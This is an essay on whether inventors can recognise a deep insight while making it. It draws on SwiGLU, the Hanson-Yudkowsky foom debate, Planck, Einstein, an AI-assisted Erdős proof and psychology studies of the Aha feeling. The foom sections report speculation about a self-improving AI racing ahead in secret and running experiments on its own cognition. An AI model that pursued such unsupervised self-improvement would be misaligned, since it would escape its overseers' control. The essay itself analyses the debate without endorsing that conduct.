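# Can people tell a clever hack from a deep insight while they are making it?

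## What is being asked, and who asked it?

Some improvements in science and engineering are tricks that work in one place, while others turn out to be ideas that much else depends on. Historians can often tell which was which years later. The question is whether the person making an improvement, or anyone watching, can tell at the time.

A small change to neural networks shows the difficulty. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Noam Shazeer (2020) rebuilt one layer of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The usual layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer replaced the first two steps with a gate, in which two matrices each multiply the input, one of the results passes through a curved function, and the layer multiplies the two results together, number by number. He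 took the gate from a 2016 paper by Yann Dauphin and colleagues. The new layer has three matrices instead of two, so he cut its width by a third to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same. After 524,288 training steps, the error in predicting missing stretches of text (measured as log-perplexity) was 1.636 with a variant called SwiGLU, compared with 1.677 for the usual layer. Changing the function without adding a gate did not reduce the error.

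Shazeer could not say why the gate helped. He offered "no explanation" and credited "divine benevolence".

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* that SwiGLU is now the default choice for that layer in large language models, but that the reason for its advantage was still unclear when they began. They offer a partial explanation. When training corrects a network's output on one example, it also shifts the output on others, and a matrix can record these influences. The ratio of that matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is called the condition number, and the standard bound on how many training steps a network needs to reach a given error grows in proportion to it. For a two-layer network with *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, they prove that gating reduces the condition number from order *n/d* to order *n/d²*. In their experiments, which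 included GPT-2, gating did little to narrow the gap between training error and error on new data, so the benefit seems to lie in faster training. The proof assumes random inputs and a simpler gate than SwiGLU, so SwiGLU's advantage is still only partly explained six years after it was introduced.

If a hack is an improvement that works in the case at hand without a known reason to expect it to work elsewhere, the gate was a hack in February 2020. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". His example was Newton's calculus, which is useful far beyond gravity. He added that having an insight means understanding what is good about an idea in a way that isn't tied to any single application. A maker can understand why an idea works at the time, but can only forecast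 whether it will make a whole range of problems easier to solve.

### How many insights does AI need?

The question grew out of an argument about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University debated "foom", the idea that an AI able to improve itself might go from weak to dominant within weeks, inside a single project. They argued on a shared blog in late 2008 and then in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, a transcript and some later summaries. Both men expected machines to eventually take over much of the world's thinking. They disagreed about whether one team could get so far ahead of everyone else, and their disagreement depended largely on what progress in AI consists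 of.

Yudkowsky thought artificial intelligence would come mostly from deep insights, and not many of them. At Jane Street, he took Judea Pearl's work on causality as the size of one insight, looked at what seemed to be understood and what was still open in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, and guessed that "about ten" more would do. He ruled out both one and a thousand. Later in the evening, Hanson objected that a machine in a basement would need a lot of powerful discoveries about the architecture of minds to beat the world, and Yudkowsky answered that one or two might be enough. Perhaps the first figure was for building a mind and the second for putting one project ahead of the others, but he did not say so.

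Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights on top of a few key ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He expected the breadth of insights to follow something like a power law, with very many that help on a narrow set of problems and very few that help on a wide one. He also did the calculation on Yudkowsky's terms. Twenty successive insights that each double a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was still far short of what the foom scenario required. He based his view partly on the economics of innovation and partly on his nine years in AI research, where experienced researchers tended to treat each new architecture as an old one under a new name.

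### A reading that neither man argued

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn reviewed some 700 pages of the debate to see whose predictions had held up. 1a3orn judged that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, but found the item about insights hard to call. 1a3orn sided with Hanson if the dispute was about the kind of work that gets AI built, citing OpenAI head Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. If "few insights" meant that the finished system would have a simple design, 1a3orn thought Yudkowsky looked better.

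Many readers disagreed. One commenter under the review wrote that the transformer's central idea was very simple, and that the first system to reach a new level of ability often includes many hacks that later versions drop. If so, a list of improvements written on launch day will overstate how many of them mattered, and the people who wrote it may not know which ones did.

A reply in the same thread listed four things the dispute might have been about: whether improvements to AI are incremental, whether they come from many people scattered over space and time, whether AI in its final form will have an elegant architecture, and whether people know when they are making a significant improvement. If they do know, the difference between a clever hack and a deep insight is "something you see from beforehand just as much as afterwards". The commenter attributed that view to Yudkowsky and its denial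 to Hanson, both on "vibes". The commenter leaned towards thinking that people often don't know, but said that it may depend on the technology and that one would have to read a thousand pages on the philosophy of progress before deciding.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky argued this point at length, but some passages in their debate are relevant. These passages fit poorly with the views the commenter assigned to them.

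Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who recognized the importance of his idea early. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers would allow sets of tools that improve one another, and he foresaw in some detail what those tools would look like. His team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed anything important. He doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped much, because the team lacked the many small improvements that only a large community produces. Hanson's argument is that early recognition brings little reward, which assumes that early recognition happens. His remark about old architectures under new names is closer to what the commenter had in mind, since it implies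 that researchers regularly think their ideas are newer than they are.

Yudkowsky conceded a good deal. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he described how one advance opens the way to another, as farming led to debt records and then to writing, and he said it was very difficult to predict what will set off such a chain. A few paragraphs later he told a story that suggests otherwise. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago was building the first nuclear reactor out of layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. On the day of the test, he predicted where the recording pen would level off, and then announced which adjustment would make it keep climbing. Herbert Anderson, who was there, recalled that everyone in the room understood the significance at once.

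Yudkowsky told the story to show that a smooth process can produce a sudden jump. It is narrower evidence about recognition than it seems, because Fermi had a theory that predicted the threshold and an instrument that showed when it was crossed. The people in the room recognised that they had reached a target they had set beforehand. Shazeer had no such theory. Anderson was also speaking from memory, and people who know how a story ended tend to remember it as more foreseeable than it was.

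### What the one question runs together

The commenter's wording mixes two moments, knowing "when they're making" an improvement and seeing its worth "from beforehand". A researcher choosing a project has no work to judge yet, and one who is halfway through may have a hunch and some partial results. Shazeer had tables of scores when he finished, and by 2026 Lyu and colleagues had six years of other people's choices to examine. Someone could be very bad at picking projects and still be quick to see what a finished result is worth.

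The answer also depends on who is judging. Makers know what else they tried and how much luck was involved, but they usually want their work to be important. A reviewer or a rival knows less about how the work went and has different interests. An outsider such as an investor mostly sees results. So when reviewers overlook good papers, we learn little about whether the papers' authors would have.

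A maker can judge an idea's depth or its significance. Depth is how general and explanatory the idea is. Significance is how much an improvement ends up mattering, and it needs a stated measure, such as performance gained, reuse or citations. SwiGLU is very significant when measured by reuse, but its depth is still an open question. The significance of Engelbart's ideas depends on the measure, because they left a large legacy but, by Hanson's account, did not make his own team radically more productive. A maker might be right about depth and wrong about significance, or the reverse, so we need to specify which we mean before we can answer "did they know?"

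Finally, a judge can make two kinds of error, missing an insight or mistaking a hack for one. Avoiding only one of them is easy, since people who call all their ideas deep will never miss a deep one. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 improvements are insights, and a good judge recognizes 9 of them but also calls 5% of the 990 hacks deep. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only 9 of the roughly 59 improvements the judge calls deep are insights. This share shrinks as insights get rarer. If Hanson's power law is right, a maker's confidence should carry little weight even when the maker has good judgement, because hacks greatly outnumber insights.

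Apart from this effect on the odds, how many insights AI needs and whether people can recognise them are separate questions. AI might need only ten insights, and a team might have one of them for years without knowing it. Or it might need ten thousand small improvements, each correctly judged to be small by the person who made it.

### Why it mattered to the debate

Yudkowsky's scenario depends on the insights being few and on people being able to recognize one when they have it. He pictured a small team that gets some new deep insights, combines them with what others have published, and builds the machine in a basement. When a member of the Jane Street audience suggested that researchers have good reasons to release partial results, Yudkowsky replied, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. That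 policy works only for people who can tell which insights are important. If a team can recognize the decisive improvement, it can keep it private, move its people and computers onto it, and be well ahead before anyone else knows there is something to copy. Otherwise, the team will publish the improvement or leave it unused, and learn its importance only when everyone else does.

A team that can't tell a hack from an insight could keep everything secret, but Hanson argued that it would then miss out on the steady trade in small improvements that makes everyone else's machines better, and would need some other huge advantage to make up for it. He pointed to Silicon Valley, where firms accept that their secrets will leak because they gain from other firms' leaks.

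Yudkowsky described a possible way round the problem too, although he did not present it as one. He expected the first working AI to run controlled experiments on its own thinking and keep whatever worked better. Such a machine would not need to recognise an insight by reflection, since a test would show the gain within hours or days. But Shazeer's own test showed only that the gate improved one model on one set of tasks, and he could not have learned from it that much of the field would adopt the gate. He published, and developers of open models were free to use the layer. We don't know whether he or Google would have held it back had they known its worth.

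## What makes an improvement an insight and not a hack?

Shazeer might have found an explanation for his gate in the month he published it, since a proof about condition numbers doesn't depend on anything that happened later. He could only have guessed how many people would use it. Whether makers can recognise an insight therefore depends on which mark of an insight we use and when anyone can check it.

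Yudkowsky defines an insight by the range of problems it makes easier to solve, which makers can only partly test while they work. They can try an idea on a second problem right away, but most of the problems in its range may not have been posed yet.

### A reason why it works

Novelty is the easiest sign of an insight to check, but probably the least useful. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, defined macroinventions as radical new ideas without clear precedent, and microinventions as small steps that improve and adapt existing techniques. Anyone who knows the existing techniques can judge an invention's novelty as soon as they see it. But Mokyr counted the hot-air balloon of 1783 as a macroinvention, although it did little for the economy, and he credited most productivity gains to microinventions.

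An explanation is a better mark of an insight. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr called the knowledge of nature behind a technique its epistemic base, and pointed out that the base can be as thin as knowing that the technique works. Around 1800, for example, the French confectioner Nicolas Appert found that food sealed in glass jars and then boiled would keep for months, but he didn't know why. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, a leading chemist, examined the jars and decided that the food kept because no oxygen was left inside. Louis Pasteur's work on microbes pointed to the right reason in the 1860s, but canners relied on trial and error until the 1890s, when Samuel Prescott and William Underwood, working at MIT, established the time and temperature needed to kill the bacteria. Mokyr thought this was typical of techniques with a thin base, and that their improvement soon slows down because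 people can't tell which variations are worth trying.

Appert's method preserved meat, vegetables, fruit and milk, so it solved many problems even though he couldn't correctly explain why it worked. Gay-Lussac's explanation was wrong. People can tell at once whether they have an explanation for their own improvement, but it may take sixty years to find out whether that explanation is right.

### A second use, or a surprising prediction

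Philosophers of science have argued at length about ad hoc hypotheses, which are similar to hacks. A scientist adds one to a theory only to save it from a failed prediction. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Karl Popper accepted a new assumption only if it made the theory easier to test. A maker can check this without running an experiment, by asking what else would follow if the assumption were true.

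Popper's own example shows how easy it is to get the answer wrong. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper cited this as an ad hoc hypothesis with no testable consequences. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that it had one. If an apparatus has two arms of different lengths, shrinking alone should produce a small shift in the light pattern as the earth's speed changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had looked for that shift in 1932 and found none. Popper conceded the point. FitzGerald and Lorentz had the right formula for the shrinking but an incomplete explanation. Einstein's special relativity had derived the same formula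 from two general principles in 1905, about thirty years before Popper misjudged the hypothesis.

Imre Lakatos proposed two tests for a change to a theory in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). The change should predict some new fact, and its author can see at once whether it does. Some of these predictions should also come true, which can take very long to find out. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the weights of all atoms are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5 times hydrogen, counted against him for a century, until chemists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights near 35 and 37. Lakatos concluded that there is no "instant rationality" in judging a line of research. A surprising prediction that comes true next week is excellent evidence for the maker's idea, but the idea may still be right if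 the prediction fails.

### What other people build on it

Thomas Kuhn's article *Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery* (1962) explains why it can be hard to say when somebody made a discovery. His main example is oxygen. In August 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas by heating red oxide of mercury, and took it for nitrous oxide. In March 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought was released by burning. Antoine Lavoisier at first reported that the gas was especially pure air, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was one of the two main components of air. Carl Scheele in Sweden may have made the gas before either of them, but he published later.

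Kuhn argued that discovering something means finding both that it exists and what it is, which takes time when no theory predicted it. He thought oxygen was discovered between 1774 and about 1777, and that any more exact date would be arbitrary. Even 1777 is early, since Lavoisier believed until his death that oxygen was the principle of acidity. Kuhn set aside discoveries that a theory predicts, such as radio waves or the missing elements of the periodic table. Their finders know what they are looking for, as Fermi did in Chicago.

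Priestley saw that oxygen was important but misunderstood what it was. He noticed that a candle burned brilliantly in the gas, suggested it might help diseased lungs, and joked that breathing it could become a fashionable luxury. But he described it in terms of phlogiston theory, which his discovery later helped to overthrow.

If an insight is an improvement that much later work builds on, the statement "Priestley had an insight in 1774" is partly a claim about the nineteenth century. The philosopher Arthur Danto discussed sentences like this, which describe an event in terms of what came later, in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). Nobody in 1618 could have reported that the Thirty Years War had just begun, because nobody could have known how long it would last. By this definition, recognising an insight early is always a forecast, which may be a good one and can be graded later.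 If an insight is instead defined by explanation, makers who understand why their idea works have already recognised it as an insight, whatever happens next.

### Can anyone foresee an idea?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge. He was arguing against the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", since anyone who could state tomorrow's result and the grounds for it would have it today. Popper thought he could prove this for any scientific predictor, human or machine, by showing that it can't work out its own future results before it reaches them. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history where it depends on new knowledge.

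Alasdair MacIntyre gave a simpler version in *After Virtue* (1981). Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts the invention of the wheel. If a listener asks what a wheel is, the person has to describe one, and has invented the wheel by describing it.

This argument applies to stating an idea before anyone has it. It mostly doesn't apply to the maker, who already has the wheel and wants to know what it is good for. The maker still can't list the wheel's uses, because they depend on axles and roads that other people have yet to think of. But the maker might expect there to be many, just as an insurer can expect a certain number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. An idea that someone already has can also support quite detailed predictions. Dmitri Mendeleev described the element gallium from a gap in his periodic table in 1871, four years before anyone found it.

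Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, believed that researchers can do something close to what Popper ruled out. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. If you know what you are looking for, you have no need to search, and if you don't, you won't recognise it when you find it. Since scientists choose good problems and solve them, Polanyi concluded that they sense a hidden order before they can put it into words. He thought they could also sense consequences of an existing idea before they could name them. This was how he explained why the followers of Copernicus insisted, for 140 years before Newton, that the earth really moves.

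Polanyi and Popper conflict less than they seem to, because a hunch that nobody can put into words doesn't state the future idea. The Copernicans are weak evidence for such hunches because Polanyi chose them knowing that they turned out to be right. Tycho Brahe was just as convinced that the earth stands still. Polanyi admitted that a sense of approaching discovery may be a delusion, but he had no count of how often it is. Counting would require recording hunches before their outcomes are known and including those that led nowhere.

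### Planck's energy quantum

Textbooks often date the start of quantum physics to Max Planck's work in Berlin in late 1900. His work is a good test case because he published what he thought at the time and kept talking about it for the rest of his life.

Planck wanted a formula for the spectrum of a black body, an object that absorbs all the light falling on it and, when hot, gives off light that depends only on its temperature. Wien's law, the best formula available, worked at short wavelengths but did not fit new measurements by Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum at long wavelengths. Planck (1900) proposed a replacement on 19 October in *On an improvement of Wien's equation for the spectrum*. He modelled the body as a collection of tiny electrical resonators and considered how the entropy *S* of a resonator depends on its energy *U*. Under Wien's law, the second derivative of *S* is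 proportional to −1/*U*, but the new data implied −1/*U*². Planck tried −1/(*U*(*β* + *U*)), which is nearly proportional to −1/*U* when *U* is small and close to −1/*U*² when *U* is large. The resulting formula fitted all the data, but at this point it was still a hack, an interpolation with no known reason behind it.

Planck presented a reason on 14 December. Ludwig Boltzmann had connected entropy with the number of ways in which a system can share out its energy. If *N* resonators share an amount *E* of continuous energy, this number is infinite. So Planck treated *E* as consisting of *P* equal parts of size *ε*, which he called "the most essential point of the whole calculation". The number of ways to distribute *P* parts over *N* resonators is

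*W* = (*N* + *P* − 1)! / (*P*! (*N* − 1)!)

With three resonators and two parts, for example, there are six ways. Taking *S* = *k* log *W* for large numbers, the entropy of one resonator is

*S* = *k* [(1 + *U*/*ε*) log(1 + *U*/*ε*) − (*U*/*ε*) log(*U*/*ε*)]

The temperature *T* follows from the standard relation 1/*T* = d*S*/d*U*, and solving for the energy gives

*U* = *ε* / (exp(*ε*/*kT*) − 1)

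An earlier result by Wien on how the spectrum shifts with temperature requires *ε* to be proportional to the frequency *ν*, so *ε* = *hν*. Planck estimated the constant *h* at 6.55 × 10⁻²⁷ erg seconds, about 1% below the modern value.

Boltzmann had done something similar in 1877. He gave a fictitious collection of molecules energies in multiples of a fixed unit (Nauenberg, 2016), then let the unit shrink to zero at the end. Planck had to keep the unit finite, because otherwise *U* would have become *kT* at every frequency and the formula would no longer have matched the measurements. According to Klein (1961), in *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory*, Planck thought he was following Boltzmann and that the discrete energies were his only innovation.

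It isn't clear that Planck took this to be a fact about nature. When *E* divided by *ε* is not a whole number, he says in the December paper to use a nearby whole number, which sounds more like advice about counting than a physical law. Darrigol points out in *The Historians' Disagreements over the Meaning of Planck's Quantum* that Planck was far more excited about the constants *h* and *k*. In December 1900 he had already used them successfully on a second problem, calculating the charge of the electron. His result was within about 3% of the modern value, much closer than most direct measurements of the time.

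Planck probably could not see the main reason his step would matter. Classical physics, applied consistently, gives *U* = *kT* and an infinite amount of energy at high frequencies. Lord Rayleigh was working on this classical result at about the same time, but Nauenberg finds no evidence that Planck knew of it. Planck was not aware of a contradiction in physics, so he was not trying to resolve one.

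Historians disagree about how much Planck understood. In *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978), Kuhn argued that Planck's resonators absorbed and emitted energy continuously, and that *ε* was only the size of the compartments he used for counting. The idea that a resonator can have only certain energies "played no role in his thought". In Kuhn's account, Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest introduced the discontinuity in 1906, and Planck accepted it about two years later. Galison, in *Kuhn and the Quantum Controversy*, called the book a major and already controversial reassessment. Klein, one of its critics, wrote that the constants convinced Planck that quanta were "more than an ad hoc hypothesis" (quoted in Clayton Gearhart's slides, *Planck, the Quantum and the Historians*). But Klein was also struck by how little Planck emphasized his most radical idea. Later historians, including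 Allan Needell, suggested that Planck left open what a single resonator does.

On Klein's reading, Planck knew he had found something real but not how much of physics it would upset. If Kuhn is right, Planck did not yet have the idea that made him famous, so it makes no sense to ask whether he recognised it.

Planck's later statements don't settle the matter. Klein's *Thermodynamics and Quanta in Planck's Work* discusses a 1910 letter to the chemist Walther Nernst in which Planck said that the quanta had excited him for ten years. *A new radiation hypothesis* (Planck, February 1911) describes the basis of his old theory as "finite, indivisible energy quanta", which is firmer than anything in the paper of December 1900. In 1931 he wrote to the American physicist Robert Wood that the step had been "an act of desperation" and a purely formal assumption he had not given much thought. However,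 Werner Heisenberg repeated a story from Planck's son that Planck said on a walk in 1900 that he might have made a discovery comparable only to Newton's. Heisenberg placed the decisive work in the summer, months before Planck had the formula. Hans Kangro, who edited Planck's papers of 1900, warned that later accounts by Planck and others are generally less reliable than the papers themselves.

### Einstein's letter of May 1905

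Einstein left better evidence, because he recorded his judgement of a paper before it was published. In May 1905 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht about four papers he planned to send him. He called the one on light "very revolutionary", but did not use that word for the paper that became special relativity. He had submitted the light paper in March, and it appeared in June.

The paper compares light with a gas. When a gas of independent particles expands, its entropy rises with the logarithm of the volume. Einstein showed that the entropy of high-frequency radiation follows the same rule, as if the radiation consisted of independent packets of energy *hν*. He then used the packets to explain three other phenomena, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He predicted that the maximum energy of these electrons rises linearly with the frequency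 of the light. Robert Millikan confirmed this about ten years later, though he still rejected the packets.

Einstein therefore had a reason, several further uses and a surprising prediction when he wrote to Habicht, although nobody had properly tested the prediction. He could see from the paper alone that packets of light contradicted the accepted wave theory, which supports the view that people can recognize a deep insight early. Boya's *The Thermal Radiation Formula of Planck (1900)* credits Einstein and Ehrenfest with seeing the break with classical physics first, so later readers understood Planck's step better than Planck had. But the letter to Habicht is a single example, and we remember it because Einstein was right. To judge how strong this evidence is, we would need to find letters from other physicists who called their own papers revolutionary.

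### A proof from April 2026

In mathematics a proof is either correct or not, which makes it easier to separate whether an idea works from how much it is worth. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in 1966. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price did not know the problem's history and that a single prompt was enough.

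The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Each number *n* in the set has the weight 1/(*n* log *n*). Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers are large, the weights can't add up to much more than 1. The best earlier bound, by Jared Lichtman of Stanford University, was about 1.399. The model proved that the total is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/log *x*, where *x* is the smallest number allowed.

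*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in terms of random paths. Each step divides the current number *n* by a random factor *q*, chosen with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*, where Λ(*q*) is log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p* and zero otherwise. From 12, the path divides by 2 or by 4 with probability about 28% each, and by 3 with probability about 44%. These probabilities always add up to 1 because numbers factor into primes in only one way. Each number on the path divides the ones before it, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once. A matching random path climbs from 1 and passes through a large number *n* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*). Adding these probabilities over a primitive set gives the probability that the path meets the set, which can't exceed 1.

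Earlier work, starting with Erdős in 1935, had in effect used a path that always divides by the largest prime factor. In the blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Tao (2026) explains that this choice favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small. The basic version of the earlier argument only gives a bound of about 1.78.

Neither Price nor the model's text singled out the important step. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was "quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. Specialists recognised the idea within days, then argued about how good it was in the comments on *Erdős Problem #1196*, a page on the website that Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs for Erdős's problems. One commenter tried similar random paths, called Markov chains, found that the obvious formulas for them came out wrong, and said the AI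 had in some sense been "lucky". Another replied that it wasn't exactly luck, because in the equation that the weights must satisfy, Λ depends on the factor *q* and not on the prime factors of *n*, so the weights can stay smooth. That helps explain why the method works, but the same commenter still suspected that the model had needed some luck to find it. A third wrote that the proof was "not merely a Markov-chain trick".

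heise online's *Creative solution* quotes a warning about survivor bias from Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the authors of the paper. People run these models on Erdős problems thousands of times, and mostly report the successes. The consultancy Arb Research then shared ten further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the same problem, with instructions not to search the internet. Eight claimed a proof, most of them after roughly an hour. Almost all used a random path that meets the set at most once, but none of them highlighted the dividing rule that had looked so lucky. This suggests that the general idea is robust, and that the rule in the first proof was one of several that would do.

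By 4 May, Alexeev and colleagues had already used the method to settle three more open conjectures about primitive sets and chains of divisors, and to shorten the proofs of two known theorems. The AI models contributed to much of this work, and one of the new results came from another largely autonomous run. Przemek Chojecki used similar methods to answer a different Erdős question, and others have applied the approach to polynomials and permutations. The method is a good candidate for an insight by Yudkowsky's definition, though most of the problems it has made easier are closely related to the first. It is harder to apply to a version of the question about real numbers, because the random paths follow an order by divisibility that real numbers lack.

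Experts' early verdicts varied with whether they were judging the argument, the result or its long-term significance. Lichtman called the argument worthy of "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs (Physics World, *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting" (Castelvecchi, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, 2026). Tao said in April that they had found a new way to think about large numbers, but that "the jury is still out on the long-term significance".

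## Does the feeling of insight show that an idea is right?

Einstein had arguments for calling his light paper revolutionary. Many other stories of discovery depend on a feeling that an answer is certain, which comes all at once with the answer and before anyone has checked it. Psychologists call this experience insight, but Yudkowsky used that word for a piece of knowledge, so "Aha" is a clearer name for the feeling. If an Aha came only with good ideas, people could recognise a good idea as soon as they had it.

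### How psychologists study the Aha

Psychologists can't produce major discoveries on demand in the laboratory, so they study insight with puzzles that take seconds or minutes to solve. One common kind gives three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). In a rebus, the way the letters appear on the page stands for a phrase. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* (Threadgold, Marsh and Ball, 2018) gives the example "BUSINES", which means "unfinished business". Other experiments use anagrams, unclear pictures, or film clips of magic tricks that the viewer has to explain.

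After each answer, solvers report whether they had an Aha, by choosing yes or no or by using a sliding scale. The usual instructions compare an Aha to a light bulb that comes on all at once, and step-by-step solving to one that slowly gets brighter. They also tell solvers that an Aha includes being fairly confident of the answer without checking it, so reports of an Aha are partly reports of confidence. Solvers usually get no feedback before they give their ratings. Most word puzzles have a single accepted answer, but a magic trick can have more than one plausible explanation. In *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017), two raters accepted either the magician's real method or another plausible one.

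### Why ratings before and after solving seem to disagree

Janet Metcalfe measured a different feeling in *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending Error* (1986). She repeatedly asked people working on a problem how "warm" they were, meaning how close they felt to the answer. When warmth rose gradually, the answer that followed was more likely to be wrong. Danek and Wiley report that a sudden jump preceded 76% of the correct solutions but also 52% of the wrong ones, so a jump raised the odds that an answer was correct by a factor of only about 1.5.

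In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) asked people after each answer whether it had come with an Aha. In all four experiments, answers that came with an Aha were correct more often than answers people worked out step by step. The largest gap was on scrambled pictures, where 78% of the Aha answers were correct, against 42% of the step-by-step answers.

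Researchers have also looked for the same pattern in other tasks. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) used magic tricks. *How and When?* (Ishikawa, Toshima and Mogi, 2019) used pictures that slowly became clearer. *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving* (Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson, 2022) collected earlier results and used false matchstick equations, which people correct by moving one stick.

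| Puzzle | Study | People | Correct with an Aha | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words | Salvi and colleagues | 38 | 94% | 78% |
| Anagrams | Salvi and colleagues | 51 | 98% | 92% |
| Rebuses | Salvi and colleagues | 110 | 79% | 63% |
| Magic tricks | Hedne and colleagues | 51 | 57% | 37% |
| Hidden objects | Ishikawa and colleagues | 10 | 98% | 90% |
| Matchsticks, no hint | Strickland and colleagues | 46 | 76% | 59% |

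The matchstick difference was not statistically significant but was about as large as most of the others, so the sample may have been too small. A much larger study, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, tested more than 400 people on three-word puzzles and found 63% against 38%.

Metcalfe found that a feeling of success predicts error, while Salvi found that it predicts accuracy. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, suggest that the timing of the ratings may explain the difference. Before solving, people rate how close they feel to an answer they don't have yet. Many of these problems mislead solvers at first, so people can feel increasingly close to the answer while approaching a plausible mistake. After solving, they can check an actual answer and quickly see, for example, that "apple" goes with all three words. Sudden jumps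 in Metcalfe's ratings were also associated with correct answers, so the two results are compatible. A researcher's sense of being close to a breakthrough is therefore much weaker evidence than the sense that a finished idea fits.

Solvers might also check their answer while rating it, and report a weaker Aha if something looks wrong. In *How Difficult Was It?* (2022), Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues found the usual link in 120 Russian speakers. Against this objection, they point out that the link also appears in experiments that record the Aha as it happens.

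### Is the Aha better than careful reasoning?

Salvi and colleagues think that Aha answers are right more often because the mind works on them unconsciously and releases them only when they are complete. People who solve step by step can guess before they have finished if time is running out, and participants had only 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle. Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that 34% of the answers to word puzzles given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and that step-by-step solvers made most of the late mistakes.

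Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022) argue in *Insight with stumpers* that this makes the comparison unfair. Salvi and colleagues excluded unanswered puzzles but kept the guesses. Wrong guesses therefore count against step-by-step solving, but failing to reach an Aha doesn't count against insight. Part of the gap may come from comparing Ahas with rushed guesses, and researchers usually have more than 15 seconds to check their reasoning.

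How closely the feeling of insight tracks accuracy also depends on the type of puzzle. In three experiments, Webb and colleagues gave about 400 students up to four minutes for each riddle or logic problem. The strength of the Aha correlated with accuracy at 0.40 to 0.50 on riddles with a misleading first impression, about 0.4 on three-word puzzles, and only 0.02 to 0.24 on problems that people can solve by ordinary logic. Answers that surprised the solver came with a stronger Aha but were slightly less likely to be correct. The feeling was most informative on puzzles that somebody had built around one hidden trick, which few research problems resemble.

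### Wrong answers that feel right

Danek and Wiley showed 70 students 37 magic tricks and collected 1,778 proposed explanations, of which 654 were correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average Aha rating was 66.5 for correct explanations and 52.3 for wrong ones. But 417 of the wrong explanations, or 37%, had a higher rating than the average correct one.

Wrong explanations were much more common than correct ones, so there were many of these false alarms. If about half of the correct explanations scored above their own average, about 330 of them came with a strong Aha, compared with 417 wrong ones. So when people had a strong Aha about a magic trick, their explanation was probably wrong more often than right, even though the feeling carried some information. On Salvi's three-word puzzles, where most answers were right, an Aha answer was right 94% of the time. New research ideas mostly fail,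 so their base rate of being right is probably closer to that of the magic-trick explanations.

Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau tried to separate feeling right from being right by using riddles that have plausible wrong answers. In one, people had to explain how a driver without headlights could easily see a cow on an unlit road under a cloudy, moonless sky. The correct answer is that it was daytime. People's certainty about their answers predicted the Aha feeling better than correctness did.

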